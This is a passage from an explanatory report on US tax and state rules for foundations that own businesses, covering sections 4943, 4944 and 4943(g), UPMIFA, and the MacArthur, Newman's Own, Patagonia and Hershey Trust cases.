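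The IRS would struggle to tax this under section 4944. The investment was prudent when the foundation made it 20 years ago, and the regulation rules out hindsight. A rise in the share price doesn't change the form or terms of the investment, and declining to sell isn't a new investment. But if the foundation bought more of the shares now, the IRS would judge that purchase in light of its current portfolio.

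Even if the IRS could show that the original purchase was imprudent, the foundation would owe an initial tax of only 10 percent of the $5 million invested, or $500,000 a year. That is less than 0.2 percent of what the shares are worth. The section 4943 tax, by contrast, is based on the current value of the excess shares.

### How courts and the IRS have applied the test

The closest case to a founder's gift of company stock is *Samuel Friedland Foundation*, which a federal court decided in 1956. The foundation owned about $900,000 of mortgages and 57,000 shares in its founder's business, worth about $1 million. The government argued that the foundation should lose its tax exemption, but the court disagreed. The property behind the mortgages was worth much more than the loans, the founder had testified persuasively about the stock's value, and the government had offered no evidence that the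 investments were risky. About half of the foundation's money was in one company, but the court did not treat that as enough to prove jeopardy.

A charity also won in *Cummins-Collins Foundation* (1950). Its organizers were buying a distillery for themselves, and had the charity buy $277,000 of 6 percent notes secured on the distillery's assets. The charity borrowed part of the purchase price from an insurance company at 4.5 percent. The insurer accepted the notes as security, which the court took as a sign that they were sound.

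Both cases are older than section 4944, but the IRS reads a 1969 Senate report as showing that Congress meant to keep the earlier meaning of jeopardy. The cases are weaker precedents than this reading suggests, because the only penalty at the time was losing the exemption, which the IRS thought had made courts reluctant to rule against charities. A court might be more willing to approve a 10 percent tax.

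More recent authority is limited. OpenJurist's *26 U.S.C. § 4944* counts eight court decisions that apply the section, the latest from an Illinois appeals court in 2020. O'Reilly's *Jeopardizing Investments* describes an IRS ruling on a foundation that held its foreign investments through a "blocker," a corporation placed between an investor and its investments for tax reasons. The IRS ruled that owning the blocker was not a jeopardizing investment. The managers had worked closely with their advisers and concluded that the arrangement would save tax and improve how the foundation managed its investments.

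The tax also raises very little money. Schmalbeck found that in 2017 foundations paid about $8.4 million for failing to meet the payout requirement and $386,850 for excess business holdings. The IRS withheld the figure for jeopardizing investments, which it does when a number might identify a taxpayer, so he suspects only one or two foundations paid. In 1988 the IRS thought low revenue showed that the rule was deterring bad investments. Schmalbeck thinks the IRS mostly ignores section 4944, and he would repeal it. Low revenue fits either explanation, but the popularity of hedge funds suggests foundation managers aren't very afraid of the tax.

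### The state duty to diversify

Foundations subject to section 4944 must also follow state law, which covers much of what the federal test leaves out. The main state rule is the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers appointed by the states, published the model text with commentary in 2006. According to Schmalbeck, every state except Pennsylvania had adopted it by 2019.

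UPMIFA applies to both private foundations and public charities. The people who manage a charity's investments must act in good faith and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. They must consider inflation, expected returns, the charity's other resources and its need for money, and judge each asset as part of the whole portfolio. They may invest in any kind of property. But the charity must diversify unless it reasonably determines that, because of special circumstances, its purposes "are better served without diversification."

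This duty covers keeping an asset as well as buying one, so it would apply to the foundation whose $5 million of shares became $300 million. A charity that receives property as a gift must also decide within a reasonable time whether to keep it, although keeping it indefinitely can be prudent.

The drafters' commentary gives only limited guidance on what counts as special circumstances. The charity must base its decision on its own needs and may not act solely for the benefit of a donor. Keeping a donor's shares in the hope of further gifts might be acceptable, depending on the facts. A donor can also override the duty to diversify with a written instruction to keep the shares, for instance in a will.

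UPMIFA excludes program-related assets, which a charity holds "primarily to accomplish a charitable purpose" and not primarily for investment. The commentary's example is a university that needs somewhere to build a dormitory and buys land next to its campus, at a price that might be too high for an ordinary property investor. The exclusion does not cover an asset that the charity holds mainly as an investment, even if the asset has a loose connection to the charity's work.

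The state exclusion is broader than the federal exception for program-related investments. Suppose a medical charity owns shares in a company developing a drug for a rare disease. The charity mainly wants patients to get the drug, but it also hopes for a large profit. The shares fail the federal test because profit is a significant purpose, but they can still be outside UPMIFA because it is not the primary one. If profit were the primary purpose, UPMIFA would apply, but the charity could still count the shares' special value to its mission as one reason for keeping them.

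### Delaware and California

Delaware's Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act and California's version, which starts at section 18501 of the state's Probate Code, impose a duty to diversify in the same words. Both exclude program-related assets, and both require decisions to be judged by the facts at the time. They differ in what each state added.

Delaware lets a charity consider social, environmental or governance values when they fit its charitable purposes. It also added a final section under which the act applies "solely to trusts and estates" that fit its definitions. Most large charities are corporations, and the section, read literally, could exclude them. But the act's definition of a charitable institution includes corporations, and the drafters wrote the model largely to bring corporations under the same rules as trusts. The rest of the section suggests that it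 was meant only to keep the act from applying to ordinary private trusts. That reading fits the act as a whole better, but a Delaware charity that is a corporation could still use the wording to argue that the duty to diversify does not bind it.

California's version was clearly written with corporations in mind, since it refers to the duties of their directors. It also presumes that a charity is imprudent if it spends more than 7 percent of an endowment in a year, although colleges are exempt and other charities can rebut the presumption. Delaware did not adopt this optional provision.

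California charity boards must also follow a second investment rule. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5240* requires the directors of a nonprofit public benefit corporation to "avoid speculation" and to consider the probable income and safety of its capital. The rule does not cover assets directly related to the charity's programs. UPMIFA, by contrast, allows any kind of investment that suits the portfolio, and a committee of the State Bar of California (2014) called the state's requirements "confusing and unclear." Under section 5240, a charity that complies with UPMIFA, where UPMIFA applies, now meets the duty to avoid speculation.

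### Who can enforce the rules

Only the IRS can impose the section 4944 taxes, and only on private foundations and their managers. The state rules are enforced mainly by the attorney general, who in most states oversees charities on the public's behalf. Unlike the beneficiaries of a private trust, the people a charity serves usually can't enforce its duties. A fellow director might be able to sue, as manager B did in the IRS's example.

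In both states, a charity that asks a court to change a donor's investment instructions must notify the attorney general, who can take part in the case. FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* has a similar rule for California charities that want to depart from the terms of a trust or agreement about making or keeping investments.

UPMIFA sets no tax or fine for failing to diversify. An attorney general who objected to a charity's large holding in one company would have to persuade the board to sell or sue. The board would have to prove only that it had reasonable grounds for keeping the shares when it made the decision, not that keeping them was the best choice.

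## MacArthur and Newman's Own: foundations given a whole company

John D. MacArthur left a private foundation an entire insurance company, and the actor Paul Newman left one an entire food business. The MacArthur Foundation sold the insurer in 1984. Newman's Own Foundation kept the food business because Congress changed section 4943 nine months before the foundation would have had to sell.

### Five years to sell

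A foundation that goes over the limit because of a gift or bequest has five years to sell the excess. During that time, the Internal Revenue Code treats the shares as if an insider held them, so the foundation has no excess to tax. But insiders' shares also reduce what a foundation may hold. If a foundation receives 60 percent of a company and then buys another 1 percent, the 1 percent is immediately over the limit.

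The five years start when the foundation receives the shares, which may be some time after the donor's death. MacArthur died on January 6, 1978, but his foundation did not get his company until December 1, so it had until the end of November 1983. The deadline stays the same if a buyer backs out, a problem that the IRS guide for examiners mentions as a likely source of trouble. The foundation also has to meet the annual payout requirement while it looks for a buyer. At today's rate of roughly 5 percent, a foundation with a $700 million company would have to pay out about $35 million a year, and it may not have the cash if the company pays no dividends.

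A foundation that knowingly buys too many shares gets no grace period. If it didn't know, and had no reason to know, that its insiders already owned shares, it gets the same 90 days as when an insider's purchase puts it over the limit. The 90 days are extended for as long as securities law prevents the foundation from selling. If insiders sell their own shares during the 90 days, the foundation must still sell the same amount. It is reasonable to treat purchases differently from bequests, since a foundation chooses when to buy shares but not when a donor dies.

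Since 1984, the IRS has also been able to give a foundation a second five years. The gift has to be unusually large, and it has to consist of diverse businesses or have a complicated corporate structure. The foundation must:

- show that it tried diligently to sell during the first five years;
- show that the size and complexity or diversity of the holdings prevented a sale, except at a price substantially below market value;
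- send the IRS and the state attorney general a plan for selling the whole excess before the first five years end, and forward any response from the attorney general to the IRS;
- satisfy the IRS that it can realistically carry out the plan in the second five years.

The attorney general doesn't have to approve the plan. The law allows only one extension, and a weak economy doesn't qualify a foundation for it. Congress wrote these conditions after the MacArthur Foundation asked for more time.

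### MacArthur's insurance company

MacArthur bought Bankers Life and Casualty in 1935 for $2,500, according to the company's own history, *Insuring America* (2004). He sold cheap policies by mail and turned the company into a billion-dollar business. He left all of its stock to the foundation, with no instructions about which causes to support. The Treasury later reported that the stock was worth about $700 million at the time of the bequest.

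In June 1983, with less than six months left, the foundation's president, John Corbally, asked a Senate subcommittee for more time. The hearing record, the Senate Finance Committee's *1983-84 Miscellaneous Tax Bills, III* (1983), explains why Bankers was hard to sell. It had about 60 subsidiaries, and its accident and health insurance business was twice as large as any that had ever been sold. It also owned hotels, golf courses, country clubs and vacant land around the United States, and few buyers wanted both the insurance business and the property. MacArthur had been the only shareholder, so the stock had no market price. The foundation and its advisers took about two and a half years, half the available time, to estimate the company's value.

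Corbally said the foundation had worked with about 130 potential buyers of all or part of Bankers, some for more than a year. It had hired two investment advisers and considered selling shares to the public. At least three negotiations were still going on at the time of the hearing.

The foundation could not afford to miss the deadline. If Bankers was still worth $700 million and no insider owned any of it, the foundation could keep 20 percent, and the other $560 million was excess. At the rates then in force, it would have owed an initial tax of 5 percent, or $28 million, for the first year. The additional tax would have been $1.12 billion, more than the company was worth.

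Complexity may not have been the only reason for the delay, since a director who works for a company has an obvious reason to want the foundation to keep it. According to Wernick's *The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation*, the first board included the president and the vice-chairman of Bankers, and a radio commentator whose program Bankers sponsored. MacArthur's son Roderick, also a director, wanted to sell quickly. He accused other directors of conflicts of interest because of their ties to Bankers, and sued several of them for mismanaging the foundation's assets and paying themselves excessive fees. The lawsuits don't prove that anybody stalled the sale, and the foundation added seven directors from outside the company in 1979.

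Senator Charles Percy of Illinois, who introduced the bill to help the foundation, argued that the abuses Congress had worried about in 1969 had not occurred, because no member of the MacArthur family worked at Bankers. This was a good answer to the complaint about family control but a weaker one to the Treasury's broader worry about charities running businesses, since executives, like a family, can use a foundation to entrench themselves.

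### What the deadline did to the price

The foundation had to sell by November 30. The Council on Foundations, which represents grantmakers, told the subcommittee that buyers might prolong negotiations to get a better deal as the deadline approached. Percy and Corbally both warned of a distress sale. Their warnings may have further weakened the foundation's bargaining position, since bidders could now read that it had found no buyer and expected a poor price.

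The Treasury agreed that a deadline weakens a seller, but it opposed Percy's bill as drafted. The bill allowed repeated extensions of at least two years each, and listed factors for the Treasury to consider but made none of them a requirement. The Treasury argued that managers who expected another extension would put off selling and then face the next deadline in the same weak position. It proposed a single five-year extension, long enough that buyers could not easily wait it out.

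The Treasury also refused to accept a recession as an excuse. In its view, a bad economy lowers a company's value but doesn't stop a foundation from selling at the lower price. This is convincing for listed shares but less so for a company as large as Bankers, because the very high interest rates of the early 1980s made it harder for buyers to borrow the money at all.

The foundation sold Bankers in 1984 to ICH, an insurance holding company. Bankers Life gives the price as $382 million, while Wernick gives it as $482 million. Both figures are far below $700 million, but the difference doesn't show how much the foundation lost by selling under a deadline, because the $700 million covered real estate as well as insurance. The MacArthur Foundation's *Our History* describes the foundation as still selling MacArthur's property in its second decade, so ICH seems to have bought only part of what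 he left. Estimates of the whole bequest also vary, from $700 million to $1 billion.

The resale price is slightly better evidence. ICH sold Bankers in 1992 for $600 million, a gain of about 5.8 percent a year if it had paid $382 million, or about 2.8 percent if it had paid $482 million. These figures leave out any dividends it collected, but US government bonds yielded more than 11 percent in 1984, so ICH does not appear to have got a spectacular bargain. The deadline very probably hurt the foundation's bargaining position, but the prices don't show by how much. The foundation had $2.5 billion in assets by 1988, so the sale did no obvious lasting damage to its ability to make grants.

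The extension became law on July 18, 1984, more than seven months after MacArthur's deadline. It mostly followed the Treasury's design, but Congress dropped the proposed requirement that the state attorney general not object. Congress made the extension retroactive to five-year periods ending on or after November 1, 1983, which was just early enough to include MacArthur's. A plan submitted within 60 days of enactment would count as on time.

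The same Act helped another foundation that had testified, the Cafritz Foundation in Washington. Cafritz and a related trust had owned all of a property management company since before 1969. The grandfathering rules gave a foundation 20 years if it owned more than 95 percent of a company by itself, but only 15 if it needed an insider's shares to reach that figure. Congress removed the difference, which gave Cafritz until 1989.

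These foundations won more time to sell their companies, but not the right to keep them. In 1982 about half a dozen foundations sought relief, and some wanted a complete exemption. The Senate agreed to help many of them, but the House accepted none of its provisions. Corbally asked only for an extension and called the duty to sell legitimate.

### How Newman's Own kept its company

Newman's Own has given all its profits to charity since Newman founded it in 1982, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Newman died in September 2008 and left the company to Newman's Own Foundation. The foundation had until November 2018 to sell or to get the law changed, Nonprofit Quarterly reported. The deadline included the ordinary five years and the five-year extension. The extension requires a plan to sell, so the foundation had to prepare for a sale it was trying to avoid.

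Newman's Own had a different argument from MacArthur's. Another insurance group could run Bankers just as well, and MacArthur could spend the proceeds on grants. But Newman's Own sells salad dressing and pasta sauce on the promise that the profits go to charity. A buyer that wanted the profits would have to drop the promise and would probably lose customers. A forced sale could therefore have destroyed some of the company's value, no matter how long the foundation had to complete it. The promise had also raised money for charity, and in February 2018 the foundation announced that total donations had reached $500 million over 35 years.

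Loeb & Loeb's *Newman's Own Foundation Pushes Through Exception* (2018) describes the foundation's years of advocacy for a new law. EY's *Bipartisan Budget Act adopts two exempt organization provisions* (2018) recounts that Congress left the provision out of the final version of its large tax act in December 2017. Congress then put it in a budget act that President Trump signed on February 9, 2018. The new section 4943(g) applies to tax years beginning after December 31, 2017, so it took effect in time for Newman's Own.

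### The conditions of section 4943(g)

Section 4943(g) lets a private foundation own all of an ordinary business indefinitely without paying either tax on excess business holdings, as long as the foundation meets every condition each year.

**The foundation must own all the voting stock** throughout the tax year. A company doesn't qualify if even one employee owns a voting share, or if it has outside voting shareholders, as OpenAI Group does. Other people may own nonvoting stock, but few investors would want it, because the company has to pay the foundation an amount equal to all its net operating income. In practice, a company that uses the exception has to grow with borrowed money or with profits it can justify keeping.

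**The foundation must have acquired its entire interest by gift, bequest or some other means besides purchase.** A foundation that inherits 90 percent of a company and buys the last 10 percent from the founder's former partner fails this condition even though it owns the whole company. Foundations therefore can't meet the condition by using their endowments to buy businesses.

**The profits must go to the foundation.** Within 120 days of the end of each tax year, the company has to distribute an amount equal to its net operating income. The law defines this as gross income minus the costs directly connected with earning it, federal income tax, and a reasonable reserve for working capital and other business needs. Suppose a company has $100 million of gross income and $80 million of deductible costs, and keeps a reserve of $3 million:

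- **Profit before tax:** $100 million − $80 million = $20 million
- **Federal income tax at 21 percent:** $4.2 million
- **Amount due to the foundation:** $20 million − $4.2 million − $3 million = $12.8 million

If its tax year is the calendar year, the company has until about the end of April to pay. The statute does not define how large a "reasonable" reserve can be. A company building a factory could presumably justify more than $3 million, but one that kept most of its profits every year would risk a dispute with the IRS.

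**The founder's family must stay out of the business.** No substantial contributor to the foundation, or member of a contributor's family, may be a director, officer, trustee, manager, employee or contractor of the company. Family here includes siblings, who do not count as disqualified persons under the ordinary rules. The company may not have an outstanding loan to any of these people. Hiring a founder's granddaughter for a summer job would disqualify the company for that year.

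**A majority of the foundation's directors must be independent**, meaning they are neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a substantial contributor. The family and the company's chief executive can still have seats on the foundation's board, as long as together they are in the minority.

The conditions address several of the Treasury's complaints from 1965. A family can't use the foundation to keep running the company, and the company can't build up cash even if the foundation never asks for a dividend. But an examiner has to look at a company's jobs, loans and dividends to check whether it meets section 4943(g), and the Treasury's fixed percentage was meant to avoid that work.

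If a foundation owns all of a $500 million company and fails a condition after its original five years have expired, its excess holding is 80 percent of the company, or $400 million. The initial tax for that year would be $40 million, unless the IRS excused it for reasonable cause. A new foundation has more room for error because it has five years after the gift to find other jobs for the family and recruit independent directors.

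Section 4943(g) also leaves the other rules in place. The foundation still has to meet the annual payout, which could be difficult if the company is valuable but not very profitable. State law requires it to diversify unless special circumstances justify keeping the company. Newman's Own has a good argument that they do, since its brand depends on charitable ownership, but an ordinary manufacturer would find it harder to show special circumstances.

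### Who has used the exception

Newman's Own is still the only well-known example. It owns 100 percent of No Limit, LLC, which makes and sells the food, according to Bromberger's *Newman's Own Gets a New Life*. The tax lawyers Fox and Headley thought Newman's Own could meet the conditions but other foundations might not be able to. The law firm Adler & Colvin (2018) expected the exception to suit business owners who didn't want their families to control the foundation or be involved in the company, but many owners of family businesses want their families to do both.

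The MacArthur Foundation might have qualified if the exception had existed in 1983. It owned all of Bankers through a bequest, no family member worked there, and Roderick was the only MacArthur on its board of eleven. It would have had to give up any loans from Bankers to the family and collect the company's profits every year. Keeping Bankers might not have been wise, because nearly all the foundation's money would have stayed in one group of companies, and most of the insurance business was in a field where medical costs were rising fast.

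### Giving the company to a 501(c)(4)

An owner can avoid section 4943 by giving shares to a social welfare organization, which is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(4). Only a 501(c)(3) organization can be a private foundation, so a 501(c)(4) can own any amount of a company indefinitely. It can also lobby without the limits that apply to charities and take some part in election campaigns.

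Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, chose this route in 2022. He and his family gave all of the voting stock, which was 2 percent of the shares, to a new trust created to protect the company's purpose. They gave the other 98 percent, which was nonvoting stock, to the Holdfast Collective, a 501(c)(4) that receives the profits Patagonia does not reinvest and spends them on environmental causes. Family members stayed on Patagonia's board, which section 4943(g) would not have allowed. That section would also have required a foundation to own the voting stock.

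The main disadvantage is that donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4). Founders may not lose much, because someone who gives unlisted shares to a private foundation can usually deduct only what the shares originally cost. The federal gift tax doesn't apply to gifts to a 501(c)(4), but the estate tax generally does apply to bequests. The route therefore works better for an owner who gives the company away while alive, as Chouinard did, than for one who leaves it in a will, as MacArthur and Newman did.

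### Pledged stock in AI companies

The five-year deadline may soon matter to the founders of AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4 percent of the company, so each pledge covers about 1.1 percent. A foundation that received one founder's shares could probably keep them all under the 2 percent safe harbor. If all seven founders gave to the same foundation, it would own about 8 percent, and the founders' own votes would count against its limit. Those votes would still be substantial, because a company the founders own together holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. The foundation might then have five years to sell down to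 2 percent, which would be far easier with listed shares than it was with Bankers. A donor-advised fund would have the same five years but could not use section 4943(g).

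## Hershey: what protects a charity's control of a chocolate company

The Milton Hershey School Trust has controlled the Hershey Company, the Pennsylvania candy maker, for more than a century. It never needed the extra time that MacArthur's foundation asked for or the exception that Congress wrote for Newman's Own. The 1969 rules for older holdings can't explain a stake this large, although people often say the Trust is "grandfathered."

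### A quarter of the shares and most of the votes

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine had no children, and in 1909 they created a trust to run a boarding school for orphan boys. In 1918, three years after Catherine died, he gave the trust nearly everything he owned, including company stock worth $60 million. The public learned of the gift five years later from the *New York Times*. By the time of Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the school took about 1,700 boys and girls from poor families. The trustee is a separate company, the Hershey Trust Company, and the school's managers come from that company's board.

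The Hershey Company has two classes of stock. A common share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten, and the Trust owns nearly all the Class B stock. The Hershey Company's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 148.1 million common shares and 54.6 million Class B shares in February 2026. The Class B stock therefore has:

- **Share of the equity:** 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 148.1) = 26.9 percent
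- **Share of the votes:** 546 ÷ (546 + 148.1) = 78.7 percent

The trustee also holds some common stock, which adds about one percentage point to its share of the equity and very little to its share of the votes. Blarkad's *Hershey Trust Co* (2026), a summary of the trustee's filing with the securities regulator, puts the trustee's reported holdings at $11.76 billion on March 31, 2026, nearly all of it in Hershey stock. The filing covers only certain US-traded securities, so it doesn't show what share of the Trust's total wealth is in Hershey. That share was 54 percent in 2005.

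If section 4943 applied to the Trust in full, and no insider owned Hershey shares, the Trust could keep 20 percent of the votes. Roughly three-quarters of its Class B stock would be excess, and that excess was worth about $8.5 billion in March 2026. The additional tax would be about $17 billion, more than the whole stake is worth.

### How the 1969 Act treated older holdings

Congress gave special terms to foundations whose holdings on May 26, 1969 were already over the new limit. The Internal Revenue Service regulation *Present holdings* sets out what those foundations could keep and for how long.

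For the first 10 to 20 years, the foundation could keep all the shares it had but generally couldn't buy more. This period was ordinarily 10 years. It was 15 if the foundation and its insiders together had more than 75 percent of the votes or of the value of the shares, and up to 20 if they had more than 95 percent of the votes.

For the next 15 years, the foundation and its insiders could together keep the percentage they had held in 1969, up to 50 percent. If the insiders had more than 2 percent of the votes, the foundation could keep no more than 25 percent.

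After the 15 years, the combined maximum fell from 50 percent to 35 percent if the insiders had stayed at or below 2 percent throughout. The foundation's own 25 percent limit still applies if the insiders ever go above 2 percent.

These limits apply separately to votes and to the total value of the company's shares. A foundation therefore couldn't meet them just by swapping voting stock for nonvoting stock of the same value, unless it cut its votes far enough to satisfy the ordinary 20 percent rule.

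The table shows the most a foundation could keep if it owned 60 percent of a company in May 1969 and the company had only one class of stock. The limit depends on whether the foundation's insiders also owned shares.

| Period | Insiders own 10% | Insiders own nothing |
|---|---|---|
| May 1969 to May 1979 | 60% | 60% |
| May 1979 to May 1994 | 25% | 50% |
| Since May 1994 | 25% | 35% |

The combined limit under this allowance also falls whenever the combined holdings fall, and it doesn't go back up. The Internal Revenue Service calls this the "downward ratchet rule." The limit stops falling at 20 percent, or at 35 percent if an outsider has effective control of the company.

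In the example with insiders, the foundation has cut its stake to 25 percent and the insiders have 10, so the combined limit is now 35. If one of the insiders sells 5 percent of the company to a stranger, the combined limit drops to 30. The foundation can still keep its 25 percent, because the insiders have only 5. But if the seller's daughter later buys that 5 percent, the insiders have 10 again, and the foundation has to sell 5 percent of the company to get down to 20. It has to do this even though the foundation and the insiders together own the same 35 percent as before the first sale.

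Issuing new shares can also trigger the ratchet, because it reduces existing shareholders' percentages. Since 1984, a net decrease of up to 2 percentage points from new shares has not counted under the Internal Revenue Code, provided the number of shares the foundation holds does not change. The published regulation still describes an older, less generous version of this exception.

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation is the usual example of a grandfathered holder. It and its trust already owned a large block of the cereal company's stock in 1969 and remained a major shareholder for decades. The grandfathering rules let such foundations keep far more stock than a new foundation could, but eventually required most of them to give up majority control.

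### Why grandfathering doesn't explain Hershey

The Trust's holdings in Hershey are far above the limits in the 1969 rules. It had 77 percent of Hershey's votes in 2000 and 79 percent in 2005, according to Klick and Sitkoff, whose figures include a few shares the trustee held for others. Even on the slowest schedule, the two transitional periods ended in May 2004, and after that a grandfathered foundation could normally keep no more than 35 percent.

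The regulation has one exception, which allows 51 percent. It covers a foundation incorporated before 1951 that had substantially all its assets in more than 90 percent of the stock of a company regulated in at least ten states. The company's sales or contracts also had to be regulated and its representatives licensed. The exception seems to have been written for the owner of one particular insurance company. It doesn't fit a chocolate maker, and the Hershey charity's 79 percent would exceed its limit anyway.

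A more basic problem with calling the Trust grandfathered is that the 1969 transition rules protect private foundations, while the School and the Trust file a joint Form 990, as public charities do. The rules would have mattered only if the Trust had later lost its public charity status. In the regulation's example, a research charity held half of a company's stock in 1969, was a public charity until 1972, and became a private foundation in 1973. It could still use the transition rules, counting from 1969.

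### A school, or a supporting organization

Klick and Sitkoff state that the Trust is exempt from section 4943 because it is a supporting organization. Citing the law professor Evelyn Brody, they add that Congress evidently created this exemption partly for Hershey. Because the School and the Trust file a joint return, the IRS might instead treat them as a single school, which would also be a public charity. Before 2006, the Trust could own any share of Hershey under either classification.

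The difference has mattered more since 2006, when Congress extended section 4943 to some supporting organizations, chiefly those the Code calls type III. Klick and Sitkoff cite the Code as it stood in 2000, before that change. Type III organizations operate "in connection with" a public charity, a looser tie than being controlled by the charity or by the same people who control it. The Hershey Trust doesn't look like a typical type III organization, because the School's managers come from the trustee's board and direct the Trust's investments. If the IRS accepts that the same people control the School and the Trust, the Trust is probably still outside section 4943. But this is an inference from how the Trust is organized, and an IRS ruling or the box the Trust checks on Schedule A would be better evidence.

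If the Trust is a type III organization that section 4943 covers, it would also have been grandfathered under the 2006 law, which applied the 1969 transition rules starting on August 17, 2006. With less than 95 percent of the votes, the Trust would have had at most 15 years before the 50 percent limit applied, unless a lawsuit suspended that period. The 15 years ended in August 2021, and the Trust still has about 79 percent of the votes, so the newer transition rules don't explain its position in 2026 either.

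The 2006 law has a clause on holdings kept for a community, which might also protect the Trust's control. Whether it applies to Hershey depends on what Pennsylvania did when the Trust tried to sell.

### The attempted sale in 2002

By 2002 Hershey stock made up 57 percent of the Trust's $5.8 billion. The collapse of technology shares and the scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made the trustees nervous about depending on one company. The state attorney general's office had reportedly urged them to diversify in December 2001. Milton Hershey's deed did not require them to keep the company and gave them full authority over the investments. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*, Hershey himself had considered selling the company more than once.

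On July 25, 2002, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell. They had rejected a smaller alternative, in which the company would buy back some of the Trust's shares at a premium. Hershey's chief executive had tears in his eyes when he told employees. Residents organized a "Derail the Sale" campaign, and the School's alumni association, six former trustees and both candidates for governor opposed the plan.

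One of those candidates was the attorney general, Mike Fisher. On August 12 he asked the local Orphans' Court, which oversees trusts, to require its approval for any sale. He later asked for an injunction to stop one in the meantime. He accepted that the Trust's lack of diversification was imprudent but argued that it didn't need to fix this within days or weeks. He also argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so the trustees could not run the Trust in a way that harmed the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity carries out its purpose, and that the deed named only the School.

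At the hearing on September 3, a former Hershey chief executive predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and close older plants, probably starting with the main factory in Hershey. The trustees' investment adviser testified that the Trust's portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's, but admitted that it had always produced enough income for the School. The judge granted the injunction the next day.

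The trustees appealed and kept collecting bids. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. On September 17, after ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The appeals court upheld the injunction the next day by four votes to one.

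The Orphans' Court lifted the injunction in October but ordered the trustees to give the attorney general prompt written notice if they ever planned to sell control again. In November, the week after he lost the election for governor, Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave the board, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale.

Pennsylvania also changed its law. It had already excused trusts created before 1999 from the express duty to diversify. An amendment signed on November 6, 2002 requires trustees of a charitable trust to consider an asset's special relationship with the local community and its economic effect there. Before selling control of a listed company that came from the trust's founder, they must notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must show by clear and convincing evidence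 that the sale is necessary either to keep the company viable and prevent a significant loss to the trust, or to avoid harm to the charitable purpose.

Philanthropy Roundtable argues that a trustee could reasonably have supported or opposed the sale, but that the attorney general and the courts reversed basic principles of trust law. The criticism of the attorney general is largely fair. The School was the only beneficiary in the deed, and his argument would let a state official block almost any sale by a charity if local people would lose their jobs. But the appeals court decided only whether the judge had any apparently reasonable grounds for a temporary order, not whether the trustees could sell.

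### The 2006 clause on community holdings

When Congress extended section 4943 four years later, it exempted certain shares. The section doesn't treat a type III organization's stake in a company as excess if, on November 18, 2005, the organization held it "for the benefit of the community" at the direction of a state attorney general or another state official with authority over the organization, and has held it on those terms ever since.

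Without such a clause, federal tax could force a charity to sell shares that a state official had told it to keep. The clause doesn't name any charity, but Congress may well have had Hershey in mind, since few charities could meet such specific conditions.

Hershey meets the date condition, because the Trust owned its stake on November 18, 2005. Whether it held the stake for the benefit of the community is debatable, because that was Fisher's argument and the trustees had opposed it. The "direction" condition is harder still to meet. Fisher's lawsuit stopped a sale, but the injunction had ended three years before the date in the clause. The remaining court order and state law required notice and made a sale more difficult, but neither obliged the Trust to keep its shares. The Trust could argue that all this amounted to direction in practice, and the clause would have little use if it excluded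 the case it seems to describe.

The Trust needs this argument only if it is a type III organization. There is good evidence that it is a public charity, and it can most likely keep Hershey because it has that status as a school or as a supporting organization under common control.

### What the failed sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used the 2002 episode to measure what the Trust's control did to the value of the company. Their method, an event study, compares a share's actual return on the day of some news with the return that the wider market would have predicted:

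*Expected return = a + b × the return on the S&P 500 index*

*Abnormal return = actual return − expected return*

They estimated *a* and *b* from the 100 trading days before the news of the sale, then calculated the abnormal return for each day until the trustees gave up on the sale.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Trustees plan to sell | +25.3% | +25.5% |
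| September 4 | Court blocks the sale | −4.1% | −4.7% |
| September 5 | Trustees appeal | +2.5% | +3.0% |
| September 18 | Trustees have rejected all bids | −11.9% | −11.8% |

The July jump was about 21 times the size of a normal daily fluctuation. Three competitors' shares also rose unusually that day, so something else may have been helping food companies. After adjusting for this, Klick and Sitkoff still found an abnormal return of 22.6 percent. When they compared the results with 600 randomly chosen days in Hershey's history, the July and September 18 results remained statistically significant, but the fall on the day of the injunction did not.

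They calculated from the July figure that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million of the Trust's. Both amounts are too high because the calculation applied the 25.5 percent gain to the company's value after the jump. Hershey was worth about $8.5 billion the day before the news, so the gain was about $2.2 billion, and the Trust's share was about $700 million.

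Klick and Sitkoff interpret the loss as an agency cost, meaning value lost because the people managing property don't own it. They argue that the trustees had enough votes to make Hershey's managers run the company well, so news of a sale shouldn't have raised the share price if the trustees had been doing their job.

But buyers often pay extra for control of a well-run company, because they expect to save money by combining two businesses or want a bigger one. Klick and Sitkoff accept this and reply that, in that case, the trustees should have sold and collected the premium for the School. The reply is convincing about the Trust's finances, but it changes the accusation, because even trustees who supervised Hershey perfectly would be at fault for turning down a high bid.

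A higher share price isn't necessarily a gain for society either. If a buyer closes a plant, the share price reflects the savings but not the workers' lost wages. Klick and Sitkoff point out that $850 million was about $62,000 for each Hershey employee, and doubt that the benefit to the town was worth so much. The corrected figure is about $51,000 per employee, which is still a lot for each job, especially as most employees would probably have kept theirs. Some of what residents feared losing has no obvious price. Florida Trend's *Business Beat* quotes August Memmi, a supervisor of the township that includes Hershey: "If Hershey goes away, we lose that identity."

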